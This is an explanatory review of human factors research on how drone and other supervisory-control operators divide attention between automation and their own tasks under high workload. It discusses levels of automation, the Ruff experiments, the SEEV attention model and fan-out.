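# How human operators divide attention between their own tasks and autonomous systems when workload is high

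## What supervising an autonomous system involves

Supervisory control means running a machine through a computer. The computer does the continuous work, while a person plans, gives instructions, watches and steps in from time to time. Airline pilots work this way for much of a flight, as do chemical plant operators and people who look after several drones at once. Most of them also have other tasks. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long examined how these operators divide their attention between the automation and their other work.

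Drones make the problem easy to see. The US Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA, ordinarily allows a pilot only one small drone at a time, but it can grant exceptions where automation and monitoring systems reduce the risk. In March 2026 Player and Stoltz (2026), in *The BVLOS Revolution Continues*, announced for the drone maker Skydio that 12 more public safety agencies, the New York and San Francisco police among them, had approval for a single pilot to oversee up to four drones. (BVLOS is flight beyond the pilot's visual line of sight.)

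A police pilot with such an approval might, for example, supervise four drones from a desk. Drone 1 is hovering over a road accident, and its battery is running down. Drone 2 is on its way to take over. Drone 3 is flying back to its dock after an earlier call, and Drone 4 has just left for a reported break-in. The screen shows all four on one map, with live video and flight data for each, and the pilot can take manual control of any of them with one click. The pilot receives a message from a dispatcher asking whether the ambulance can get past the blocked lane, then another asking for a description of a car. As the second message arrives, Drone 4's software proposes a new route around a crane, which the pilot must approve or reject.

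The relief flight and the overlapping calls come from police uses described in DroneXL (2026), a trade publication. The request for approval is made up for the example, since Skydio's routing software picks a path with very little input from the pilot.

A pilot supervising several drones plans where each one should go, instructs the software, monitors the flights, intervenes when something goes wrong and learns from the result. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, takes these five roles from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. It adds that how much the operator needs to monitor and intervene depends on how good the planning and instruction were. For example, if the pilot draws a no-fly zone badly at the start of a shift, the flights will need more attention later.

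Each role takes some of the pilot's time for looking, thinking and acting. Attention allocation is how a person divides that time among tasks. Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited mental capacity, and researchers measure it with ratings, performance or bodily signals such as heart rate. The number of drones is a poor measure of workload, because supervising four drones cruising home may be less demanding than supervising one over a crowd.

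The pilot also needs situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For example, the pilot notices that Drone 1 has a fifth of its battery left, understands that it will have to leave before Drone 2 arrives, and anticipates a gap in the video just as the ambulance gets there. Messages can disrupt this awareness. Chen and colleagues cite a 2004 simulation in which instant messages drew people away from supervising missiles and left them with poorer situation awareness when they came back.

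### The control loops of a drone

A control loop is a repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) represents the work of flying an unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), or drone, as a set of these loops, one inside another. The innermost loop, motion control, keeps the aircraft stable. The navigation loop around it keeps the aircraft on its route, on schedule and out of forbidden areas. In the outermost loop, mission and payload management, somebody watches what the sensors pick up and decides how to respond.

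Health and status monitoring, the continual check that every system is working within normal limits, applies to all of these. Cummings and colleagues draw it with a dashed line because a human attends to it only now and then. When the person is busy with something else, monitoring has much lower priority.

If an inner loop fails, the loops outside it fail too, because each one depends on the one inside it to carry out its commands. The pilot can answer the dispatcher's question about the ambulance only if the camera is over the accident. The camera is there only if the drone has followed its route, and the drone can follow a route only if it stays in the air. The inner loops don't depend on the outer ones, so a pilot who misreads the video still has a drone in stable flight.

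This gives the loops an order of priority and explains why manual flying leaves so little capacity for other work. If Drone 2 drifts in a gust and the pilot takes over by hand, keeping it steady takes most of the pilot's mental capacity, and the rest has to cover navigation and mission decisions for four aircraft. Cummings and colleagues connect violations of the priority order with numerous crashes of the Predator, a large US military drone, in which operators either ran out of mental capacity or used it on the wrong loop.

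Automating the inner loops relieves the pilot of that work. Cummings and colleagues compared nine study conditions, eight with unmanned vehicles and one from air traffic control, and found automatic motion control in all of them. The number of vehicles one person could supervise without an unacceptable loss of performance, which later researchers call fan-out, ranged from one drone that the operator navigated to 12 cruise missiles that flew and navigated by themselves. The comparison is rough because the studies took place in simulators and Cummings and colleagues assigned the levels of automation themselves after the studies were done.

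Automating the flying does not change which loop is most critical, but it leaves the pilot with the least reason to look at that loop. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same difficulty in industrial plants, where designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the remaining tasks and the job of watching the automation. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, so an alarm has to detect faults, and somebody has to notice when the alarm itself stops working. The drone pilot may miss the same fault as Bainbridge's operator, but from having too much to do rather than too little.

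### How much the machine decides

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its human factors design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing a function that a human used to do. The level of automation is how much of the task the machine does and how much the person still decides. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-level scale in 1978, and researchers still use it as a common reference. The table applies the scale to Drone 4 and the crane.

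| Level | What the computer does | Drone 4 and the crane |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The pilot works out the detour and flies it |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists every possible route |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows one route |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The drone takes the route after a yes |
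| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The drone takes the route unless the pilot stops it in time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person as necessary | The drone takes the route and the screen reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The pilot has to ask about the detour |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | The pilot may never hear of the detour |
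| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person | The pilot has no part in it |

Level 1 is manual control. Cummings and colleagues put management by consent at levels 4 and 5, where the automation proposes an action and waits for the person's approval. Management by exception is level 6, where the automation acts unless the person vetoes it. Different functions of one aircraft can be at different levels at the same time. Drone 4 may stabilize itself at level 10 and replan its route at level 5, while the choice of which call it attends stays at level 1.

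For a busy operator, the result of doing nothing matters most. Under management by consent, Drone 4 waits in front of the crane until the operator answers its request, and with more drones the unanswered requests pile up and can overwhelm the operator. Under management by exception, the drone moves on whether or not anybody has looked at the new route, so a bad decision can get through.

During the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system operated under management by exception, with operators given about 15 seconds to veto a launch. It shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings and colleagues treat the case as automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it. They also report that the displays were confusing and often incorrect and that operators lacked training, so the veto rule alone doesn't explain the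 shootdowns.

### Monitoring, reliance and engagement

As workload rises, operators could plausibly give the automation either more or less attention. In *Multi-Drone Operations*, written for Skydio, Charlton argues that autonomy should handle routine flying so that the pilot can stay focused on the incident. If that works as intended, the aircraft get less attention when the incident needs more. Charlton accepts that this model fails if extra drones add workload faster than the system can reduce it.

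In its *Part 107 Waiver Safety Explanation Guidelines and Guiding Questions* (2023), the FAA asks anyone who wants to fly several drones how the pilot will know that one has failed and how the pilot will respond if several fail at once. For flights out of the pilot's sight, the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Skydio requires a control station that displays altitude, position, direction and flight mode, and alerts the pilot to degraded performance. These rules make the information available, but they don't ensure that a pilot busy with other tasks, such as answering messages, will look at it.

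Another view holds that busy operators turn towards the automated control loops. The experiments with simulated drones that Ruff, Narayanan and Draper published in 2002 are a natural place to start testing it, but "turning towards automation" could mean three things. It could mean more monitoring, which is looking at the automation or checking what it is doing. It could mean more reliance, which is acting on the assumption that the automation is working, without checking it. Or it could mean more engagement, which is choosing to switch on an automated function or use an automated aid. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) calls engagement "use". It lists trust, mental workload and risk among the influences on use, and warns that large differences between individuals make it hard to predict.

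The drone pilot's engagement, monitoring and reliance can change in different directions when workload rises. In a quiet hour with two drones out, the pilot might glance at each one's position and battery every ten seconds, and fly the last stretch to a scene by hand. When the accident, the break-in and the messages arrive together, the pilot leaves all the flying to the software, so engagement goes up. For the next minute and a half, the pilot looks only at the accident video and the message window, and monitoring falls to almost nothing. Reliance is far higher than it was an hour ago, because the pilot is acting as though Drones 2, 3 and 4 are where they should be. An observer who counted how often the pilot switched on automatic flight would correctly report a turn towards automation, while one with an eye tracker would correctly report a turn away from it.

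Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. They monitored the aid but hardly relied on it.

A pilot who approves Drone 4's new route without opening the map is showing compliance, which means acting on the automation's alert or recommendation. Reliance describes how operators behave when the automation gives no alert or recommendation. Chen and colleagues describe experiments in which false alarms reduced compliance and missed failures reduced reliance, although in a later experiment false alarms reduced both.

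If the drones rarely fail and the alarms are good, the pilot may be right to go ninety seconds without checking them. An operator is complacent when they check less often than the risk of failure warrants and miss failures as a result. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention, as they do for the pilot.

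### What each kind of evidence can show

A model of attention uses assumptions, such as how often a display changes and how serious it is to miss a change, to calculate where an operator should look or probably will. Its predictions are precise enough to test, but they cannot show that people behave that way. In a performance experiment, researchers vary the number of drones or the level of automation and record speed, errors and missed targets. If the experiment is well designed, they can tell what caused a change in performance, but they still have to infer where attention went. A pilot who missed a failing drone may have been looking elsewhere, or may have looked straight at it without understanding what they saw. Eye trackers are the most direct measure of monitoring because they record where the eyes point and for how long, but people can look at something without registering it. Bainbridge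 points out that operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Engagement is easier to measure, since software can record every time somebody switches a function on or off. Researchers usually have to infer reliance from the checks that an operator skips.

Field observation shows how operators work with real consequences, colleagues and interruptions. However, the observer cannot set the workload or make a drone fail, so causes are hard to separate. Laboratory results still need to be compared with field observations. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of automation levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They also agree that human factors research should move from constrained artificial situations to the problems that designers of real operating environments face.

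## The Ruff experiments with simulated drones, 2002 and 2004

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, asked 12 people to find and attack targets with simulated drones. Each participant handled one, two and four drones at different times, under manual control, management by consent and management by exception. Participants had a decision aid, which is software that recommends actions. The researchers made the aid always right for one group and wrong 5% of the time for the other. They told neither group how accurate its aid was, so participants had to judge that from experience.

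All three variables could affect attention. More drones usually mean more workload. The level of automation determines what happens if the operator does nothing, and the accuracy of the aid determines whether its advice is worth checking. Operators gain nothing by checking a perfect aid, although they may not know it is perfect. If the aid is 95% accurate, about one in every 20 recommendations is bad, and the operator has to check them to find out which.

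The paper's abstract lists five measures: mission efficiency, the percentage of wrong recommendations that participants detected, and ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust. Most of the detailed results here come from a review by Chen and colleagues, which adds a sixth measure, survivability.

### Performance and wrong advice

Mission efficiency was the number of targets destroyed divided by the number of missiles fired, so an operator who destroyed eight targets with ten missiles would score the same as one who destroyed four with five. Survivability was the amount of simulated damage the drones took. Management by consent gave the best results on both measures.

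The efficiency score rewards care more than speed, which may have helped consent. A slow, suspicious operator wastes few missiles under consent but might attack fewer targets in an hour than one who lets the automation proceed, and the ratio would not show that difference.

Coovert, Prewett and colleagues (2010), in *Development of Principles for Multimodal Displays in Army Human-Robot Operations*, summarize the same experiment by number of drones. Participants made the fewest errors in rejecting wrong advice with one drone, targeted most accurately with two, and reported the most workload with four. These results fit fairly well with the review's other 17 studies of multi-robot control, in which people with more vehicles often got more done in total but tended to make more mistakes and react more slowly.

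The errors in rejecting wrong advice are the performance result most directly related to attention. Operators followed bad recommendations more often when they had more than one drone to look after. They probably checked the advice less often or less thoroughly, but they may instead have checked it and no longer known enough about each drone to see what was wrong. The evidence is limited because only the group with the 95% aid received any wrong advice.

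### Workload, awareness and trust

Higher levels of automation reduced participants' workload more when the mission was more demanding, either because there were more drones or because the aid was less accurate. For example, people using the 95% aid reported more workload under consent than under exception. Chen and colleagues attribute this to participants not trusting the aid and spending extra time checking it before they approved anything.

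Double-checking is a form of monitoring, and it is the result from the 2002 experiment that comes closest to supporting the idea that operators turn towards the automation. But according to Chen and colleagues, participants double-checked because the aid made mistakes. An operator with only one drone would also have this reason to double-check if the aid were unreliable, and an operator with four drones would have much less reason to do so if the aid were perfect. The result therefore links monitoring to doubt about the automation but leaves open whether monitoring rises with workload.

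Under exception, participants reported less workload and performed worse. Chen and colleagues describe them as satisficing, or settling for a result that is good enough. This suggests they relied on the automation, since the easiest way to save effort under exception is to let its choice stand without examining it. Participants thus seem to have checked the same slightly faulty aid less under exception than under the other rule, and the two rules differed in what happened if the operator did nothing.

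Situation awareness was highest under consent, lower under manual control and lowest under exception. It fell in all three conditions as participants took on more drones, most steeply under manual control. That steep fall fits the control-loop account by Cummings and colleagues, in which flying by hand leaves little capacity for anything else. The low ratings under exception need another explanation, because the automation had taken work away. Perhaps participants who didn't have to approve an action had less reason to find out about it.

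When the aid was perfect, trust rose with the number of drones under both manual control and consent, and was highest under consent. When the aid was 95% accurate, trust fell as the number of drones rose, under both consent and exception. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, the 2007 analysis by Cummings and colleagues, adds that trust was better when the person took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions.

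One possible reason for the fall is that participants who did not know the error rate may have reacted to the number of mistakes they saw. If four drones produce four times as many recommendations as one, a 5% error rate produces four times as many mistakes in the same period. An operator could therefore trust the aid less with four drones than with one, even though it was equally accurate.

Participants could also open a three-dimensional view of the mission, but they used it only when workload was low. Of the 2002 results, this comes closest to showing what people chose to look at. They narrowed their attention when busy by giving up an optional source of information, similar to the police pilot who looks only at the accident video and the message window. The result doesn't show how they used the time they saved. They may have used it to look at the aid's recommendations, the targets or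 whichever drone was in trouble.

The abstract lists no measure of gaze, so where operators directed their attention in this experiment can only be inferred from performance, ratings or use of that view. These suggest that operators checked less effectively with more drones, checked more when the aid was unreliable under management by consent, and relied more on it under management by exception.

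### The 2004 follow-up

Two years later, Ruff, Draper and other colleagues published *Exploring Automation Issues in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* in the conference proceedings *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference*, edited by Vincenzi (2004). The paper describes two studies with 16 participants each. The researchers dropped manual control and compared only management by consent and management by exception.

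Participants sat in front of two screens. One showed a map with the drones' routes, targets and threats. The other showed a queue of pictures from the drones' cameras, on which software had drawn red squares around suspected hostile targets. In each 16-minute trial, participants handled four kinds of event, listed here in order of priority.

| Event | What the participant had to do | Events with two drones | Events with four drones |
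|---|---|---|---|
| Unidentified aircraft | Click on a red airplane symbol and enter a code | 2 | 2 |
| Proposed new route | Check it for threats and other drones' paths, then accept or reject it | 16 | 16 |
| Target image | Check and correct the red squares, then accept or reject the image | 34 | 66 |
| Status light | Respond when the green light gave way to yellow or red | 16 | 32 |

That makes 68 events with two drones and 116 with four. Doubling the number of drones raised the number of events by about 70%, from one every 14 seconds to one every 8.

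The automation helped with the routes and the images. Under exception, participants had 15 seconds to answer a proposed route and 40 seconds to answer an image. The automation's accuracy again differed between groups, by far more than in 2002. It was right 75% of the time in the low-reliability group, compared with 98% of the time on images and always on routes in the high-reliability group. With four drones, a participant could expect mistakes in about 16 of the 66 images in the low-reliability group and one or two in the high-reliability group.

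With more drones, participants were slower to deal with the routes, the images and the status light, and their drones spent more time in threatened areas. They rated the work with four drones as more demanding and difficult, and the system as less trustworthy. When the automation was less reliable, they processed fewer images, made more errors and trusted it less.

The study used the status light to test monitoring. The light represented the panels that would report faults in a future control station, and it had the lowest priority of the participants' tasks. Participants noticed or dealt with changes in the light more slowly when they had four drones, as expected if monitoring suffers under load. However, they were also slower on routes and images, so the results don't show whether they sacrificed the status light in particular or reached everything later.

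Performance under consent and exception "varied little and did not show a consistent trend across measures". Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues call the comparison questionable because participants hardly let the automation act. They took about 12 seconds per image at both levels of automation. Under exception, the software would act only after 40 seconds, and participants had usually answered long before then. For them, exception worked much like consent, because they were deciding on the software's proposals themselves.

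One sign that automation did more when workload rose was that it acted by itself more often with four drones than with two, because participants were less likely to answer first. For images, this amounted to only around 1% of the total, or less than one image per trial. In such cases, a participant may have relied on the software, deciding after a look at the queue that it could handle the image, or may have been too busy with a route to reach the image in time. The log would record the same automatic action either way. The lower trust ratings with four drones make a deliberate handover a little less plausible.

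### Shorter time limits

To find out whether the generous time limits had made the automation irrelevant, the researchers ran another study with 16 people, who each supervised four drones throughout. Half of each participant's trials kept the old limits, and the rest had limits of 15 seconds for an image and 10 seconds for a route. The researchers also made the route decision harder by having participants read two fuel levels and a resource level and apply a formula, such as accepting the route if the first fuel level plus half the second was above 5 and resources were low. At the longer limit, this took 2.2 seconds more than the old task.

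The shorter limits led to more automatic actions. The automation processed 12.4% of the images in those trials, or about eight out of 66, compared with 1% in trials with the longer limit. Participants still handled most images and routes themselves, taking an average of 11.7 seconds per image and 7.2 seconds per route.

The automation's share of the work rose from 1% to 12.4% under the shorter time limit, but these percentages don't show whether operators chose to rely on it more. If people take about 12 seconds on average over an image, some of their answers will take longer than 15 seconds and hardly any will take longer than 40. Cutting the limit from 40 seconds to 15 would therefore produce more automatic actions even if everyone worked as before.

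Participants' ratings suggest that they did not welcome the help. Under management by exception, they found the shorter time limit more demanding and more difficult, while under management by consent they rated both limits about the same. They were also less confident with the shorter limits. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues had expected management by exception to reduce workload, but it seemed to increase it. They suggest that participants felt pressed to respond before the software could carry out a mistake.

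Under management by exception with a 15-second veto limit, the software acts alone unless the operator stops it in time. This plausibly draws more of the operator's attention to the automation, because someone who doesn't trust the software will look at each new image sooner than they otherwise would. By contrast, airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's 1998 survey preferred management by exception when time was short and workload high.

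Participants processed images fastest under management by exception with the shorter time limit, as this account predicts. The cut-off may explain part of that result, because an image that would have taken someone 25 seconds could not raise the average if the software dealt with it after 15. The workload ratings are better evidence of pressure than the times.

The comparison with consent also does not show that people under consent cope well with time pressure. In the first study, consent trials never timed out. If the limits in the second study worked the same way, missing a limit under consent had no automatic consequence. Participants would then have had little reason to feel hurried, which would explain their flat workload ratings.

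Images and routes alone may have filled about 15 minutes of a 16-minute trial: 66 images at 11.7 seconds each take almost 13 minutes, and 16 routes at 7.2 seconds each take almost 2. The recorded times may include some waiting in the queue, so the true figure could be lower. Participants still had a great deal to do, and they mostly did it themselves even though the automation could have done some of it. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues conclude that they preferred to respond manually. In 2002, according to Chen and colleagues, operators with complex tasks had tended to prefer management by exception.

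Working by hand was sensible for the low-reliability group. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis by Wickens and Dixon in which automation that was right less than about 70% of the time was worse than none, and this group's software, at 75%, was not far above that. Working by hand is harder to explain for the people whose software was right 98% of the time. They may not have known how reliable it was. They also had no better use for the time they would have saved, since checking images and routes was most of the job.

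### What later papers made of the 2004 studies

Later accounts of these results conflict. Cummings and colleagues cite the 2002 and 2004 papers together as evidence that consent is better than exception, with the best performance, situation awareness and trust for up to four drones. In a 2009 master's thesis, *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, Reynolds describes the 2004 work as showing higher workload and poorer performance under exception. Chen and colleagues report that, unlike in 2002, consent did not lead to significantly better performance in 2004.

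Chen and colleagues are right. The 2004 paper reports little difference between consent and exception in its first study. In the second, the only significant differences it reports in performance or ratings depended on the time limit. Exception raised workload when the limit was short, so the thesis is partly right about workload. Nothing in the paper supports the thesis's statement about performance. The only significant performance difference involving the level of automation in the second study was that participants handled images faster under exception when the limit was short.

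Coovert and colleagues instead conclude from the paper that the reliability of the automation mattered more than its level. That is a fair summary of the first study, where low reliability reduced both output and accuracy. It fits the second study less well, because reliability significantly affected only one measure there, the percentage of images that participants processed correctly.

The misreading turns one favorable experiment into two. The case for consent in this line of work rests on the 12 people who took part in 2002. The 2004 studies do not refute that result either, because the automation rarely acted in them, so they could show little about what happens when it acts wrongly. The tasks and measures also differed: in 2002 the researchers counted missiles and targets, while in 2004 they timed people checking pictures. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues cite the 2002 experiment as support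 for a middle level of automation, alongside other work suggesting that the benefit depends on the task. A 2006 experiment by Cummings and Mitchell found that operators who had to replan a lot did worst under something close to consent.

Reynolds also compared management by consent with management by exception on the same simulator, MIIIRO. The participants were pilots, air traffic controllers and people from human factors. Reynolds found no significant differences in performance, workload or situation awareness. This matches the actual 2004 results but contradicts the description of them in Reynolds's thesis. Reynolds also reproduces a chart that lists lower workload as an advantage of management by exception, a few lines after stating that the 2004 study found higher workload.

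### Limits of the two experiments

The samples were small. If the 2002 groups were equal, six people used the perfect aid and six used the 95% aid, so one unusually suspicious participant would make up a sixth of a group. The findings about trust and double-checking depend on comparing those groups. The comparisons between levels of automation and numbers of drones are more reliable, because each participant experienced all of them, so their own results could be compared across conditions. The 2004 finding of little difference between consent and exception is also uncertain because, with 16 people in each study, a moderate advantage for either could easily have gone undetected.

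The police pilot supervising four drones also has work that does not come from the drones, such as answering a dispatcher. Ruff's participants had very little work of this kind. Nearly everything they did in 2004 was a response to an image, a route or a status light, and the only outside interruption listed was an unidentified aircraft that appeared twice per trial. The experiments therefore show how people divided their effort among several drones, but provide much less evidence about how people divide it between drones and other work. Someone who also had to answer a phone and think about an injured driver might have been much more willing to let the software process the images.

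The sixteen-minute trials were also short. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues expected that people might leave more to the automation in longer trials, as their vigilance declined. A participant who has just finished training and knows the trial will soon end can keep up a level of manual effort that nobody could sustain for a whole shift. A wrong decision in a simulator loses only a point or two, which may make participants more careless than real operators, or more willing to experiment.

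The ratings also need to be read with caution. A workload rating records how demanding the work felt, and two people can give the same rating while looking at different things. Ratings of situation awareness have a particular weakness, because people can only mark themselves down for what they know they missed. A participant who never noticed that a drone had flown into a threatened area might sincerely give a high rating.

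## Models that predict where an operator's attention goes

Ruff's results don't show where participants were looking. A model of attention can use the displays and the operator's tasks to predict where the operator will look, and researchers can test the prediction with an eye tracker.

### The SEEV model

SEEV is a widely used model of where people look, named after salience, effort, expectancy and value. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and others have developed it since 2001, largely for aviation. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, describe how they built it into software that simulates a pilot. They write it as:

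P(AOI) = s × S − ef × EF + ex × EX + v × V

P(AOI) is the probability that the operator looks at an area of interest, such as one display. The capital letters stand for properties of that area, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each property affects where the operator looks.

Salience (S) is how strongly an event on the display catches the eye. Gore and colleagues score it from 1, for a change with no increase in brightness, to 4, for repeated flashing. Effort (EF) is the work of moving the eyes or head, and it is the only term that makes the operator less likely to look. It equals the angle from the current point of gaze divided by 90 degrees, with a maximum of 1. Expectancy (EX) is how often the operator expects to see something new, which modelers estimate from the display's rate of change. An altimeter in a steady descent scores zero because the pilot already knows what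 it will show.

To calculate a display's value (V), the modeler multiplies the importance of each of the operator's tasks by the display's relevance to that task, then adds up the results. In one example, avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8, and holding speed and heading has an importance of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5.

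### A worked example

Suppose the police pilot has two displays. The incident display shows the accident video and the dispatcher's messages, which the pilot handles by hand. The flight panel, 30 degrees to one side, shows the routes and batteries of the autonomous drones. The pilot is looking at the incident display, so effort is zero for that display and 30/90, or 0.33, for the panel. All the weights are 1 and nothing is flashing.

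In a quiet hour, both displays change slowly and score 0.33 for expectancy. The incident and the flights matter equally, so each display has a value of 0.5. The incident display scores 0.33 + 0.5 = 0.83, and the panel scores −0.33 + 0.33 + 0.5 = 0.50. Dividing the panel's score by the total of 1.33 gives it a 38% chance of getting the next look.

Then the accident gets worse and messages pour in, so the incident display changes constantly and its expectancy rises to 1. The incident now also matters more than the flights, so the values change to 0.6 for the incident and 0.4 for the flights. The incident display scores 1.60 and the panel 0.40, so the panel's chance falls to 20%. The drones are flying exactly as before, but they lose attention because the incident has become busier and more important.

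| Situation | Incident display | Flight panel | Panel's chance of the next look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, pilot trusts the drones | 0.83 | 0.50 | 38% |
| Quiet, pilot expects frequent faults | 0.83 | 1.17 | 58% |
| Busy, pilot trusts the drones | 1.60 | 0.40 | 20% |
| Busy, trusted, panel moved next to the video | 1.60 | 0.73 | 31% |
| Busy, pilot expects frequent faults | 1.60 | 1.07 | 40% |
| Busy, trusted, a request appears without flashing | 1.60 | 1.40 | 47% |
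| Busy, trusted, a request flashes | 1.60 | 4.40 | 73% |

The numbers are invented, and other choices would change the percentages, but the direction of each effect follows from the formula. It predicts that operators will look at the automation less when the manual task is faster or more important, and more when there is an alert, the automation's display is nearer, or they expect trouble.

SEEV has no separate term for trust. In the example, distrust raises expectancy, because a pilot who expects faults expects to see something new on the panel. Distrust increases monitoring at both levels of workload, but a pilot whose distrust stays constant still looks at the panel less when busy (40% compared with 58%). Monitoring rises with workload only if distrust also rises enough to outweigh the manual task's demand for attention. That could happen with more drones, since trust in the 95% accurate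 aid fell as the number of drones increased in Ruff's 2002 experiment.

### How well SEEV fits real gaze

*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) reports that in light-aircraft studies, SEEV accounted for more than 90% of the variation in how long pilots looked at different areas. It accounted for 75% in the automated cockpit of a simulated Boeing 747, which is closer to supervisory control. Some of this agreement comes from tuning. In the 2009 work, the researchers scored the main flight instrument 0.7 for both rate of change and value, and the view outside 0.3, because these settings reproduced the gaze recorded in earlier experiments.

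Wickens and colleagues then tested an extended version that predicts whether a pilot will notice an unexpected event, such as another aircraft on the runway. It counts an event as missed if the simulated eye hasn't reached it within 7.5 seconds, a limit they chose because it fitted earlier data. They compared its predictions with pooled results from 25 simulator studies, in which pilots missed about a third of such events. Across six conditions, predicted and observed miss rates had a correlation of 0.73, and every prediction was within 14 percentage points of the observed rate. With only six conditions, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in ten.

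The pooled studies partly support the role of expectancy. Pilots missed 50% of events outside the window when the event was the first surprise of the experiment, but only 23% when an earlier surprise had alerted them. For events inside the cockpit, they missed 41% in both cases. The difference for outside events may be inflated, because more of the first-surprise studies used a display that drew pilots' eyes down into the cockpit.

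Experts can instead choose the values without fitting them to the gaze data. Grundgeiger, Hohm and colleagues (2021), in *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure*, had three specialists choose values to predict the gaze of 61 anesthesiologists, who wore eye trackers while anesthetizing a simulated patient. The model left out salience and effort, because an expert's gaze should ideally depend only on where information changes and how much it matters. The predictions correlated at 0.78 with the time participants spent looking at each area, accounting for about 61% of the variation.

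While inserting the breathing tube, the most demanding phase, participants spent more than 90% of the time looking at the patient and less than 1% looking at the monitoring equipment. Only 13 of the 61 noticed the heart rate drop from 74 to 51. People whose gaze fitted the model better noticed slightly more (correlation 0.26). A model that predicts gaze fairly well can therefore still predict poorly what an operator notices.

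Effort matters in simpler settings too. In *Expectancy or Salience?*, a replication of John Senders' dial-watching experiments, people matched their looks to each dial's rate of change more closely when the fast dials were in the center than at the edges. According to *Supervisors’ Visual Attention Allocation Modeling Using Hybrid Entropy*, the results of SEEV and related models have varied significantly because modelers include different factors and calculate them differently.

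### Tasks that hold attention

SEEV has no term for how absorbing a task is. A related model, strategic task overload management (STOM), uses each task's priority, difficulty, interest and salience to predict when an overloaded person will switch tasks. In *Visual attention allocation between robotic arm and environmental process control*, Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues tested STOM with just over 50 people who ran a simulated spacecraft's life support while moving a robotic arm. Some steered the arm by hand. Others had an autopilot but still had to control the arm's speed, watch for hazards and choose camera views.

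Automating the arm led the autopilot group to look at it less and at the life-support display more, even though the researchers had told everyone that both tasks were equally important. *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation* (Cui, Sato and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar shift away from an automated monitoring task when manual tracking got harder.

STOM accounted for 96% of the variation in attention across eight conditions, using participants' own ratings of the tasks. The researchers left out priority, which seemed to have little influence. After seeing that people stayed longer on harder tasks, they also changed the model so that difficulty attracts attention instead of repelling it. The 96% therefore measures how well the revised model fits this experiment, and a new experiment is needed to test its predictions.

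### Fan-out and the time vehicles spend waiting

SEEV estimates where the next look will go. Fan-out estimates how many vehicles one person's time can cover, using measures that Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced for robots. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while the operator ignores it. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to bring it back up to standard. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the original formula as:

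Fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a drone can fly for five minutes without help and then needs one minute of the pilot's time. During those five minutes, the pilot can give a minute each to five other drones, so fan-out is 5/1 + 1 = 6. The calculation assumes that the pilot relies completely on each drone during its neglect time.

Six drones also leave the pilot no time for anything else, including answering the dispatcher, because each drone needs one minute in every six. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Under that threshold, the pilot could supervise four drones, which take up 67% of the time, but not five, which take up 83%. Cummings and Mitchell did not test the threshold, and they point out that it treats every kind of busy time alike. Ruff's 2004 participants, whose work on images and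 routes left them little spare time, were probably well above it.

The original formula also assumes that the pilot responds as soon as a drone needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add the time that a vehicle spends waiting (WT):

Fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A drone may wait in a queue while the pilot deals with another one, or it may wait because the pilot has lost situation awareness and doesn't know that it needs help. If the drones in the example wait an average of 10 seconds in the queue and 30 seconds unnoticed, fan-out falls by a third, to 300/(60 + 40) + 1 = 4.

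To measure real waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people supervise four simulated drones on an attack mission. Each person used one of four versions of a planning aid. The simplest showed the schedule as a table, another showed it as a timeline, and a third added recommendations for avoiding busy periods. The most automated version used management by exception, arming and firing weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Everyone completed one session with seven events that required replanning and another with 13.

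An interaction took 82 seconds on average, and waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds. Waits caused by lost situation awareness, when the operator had not noticed a problem, averaged 264 seconds. They made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Adding the waits to the formula for the harder session reduced estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the aid. The reduction was 36% under management by exception, where the automation should have removed most of the other delays, and Cummings and Mitchell attribute it to lost situation awareness.

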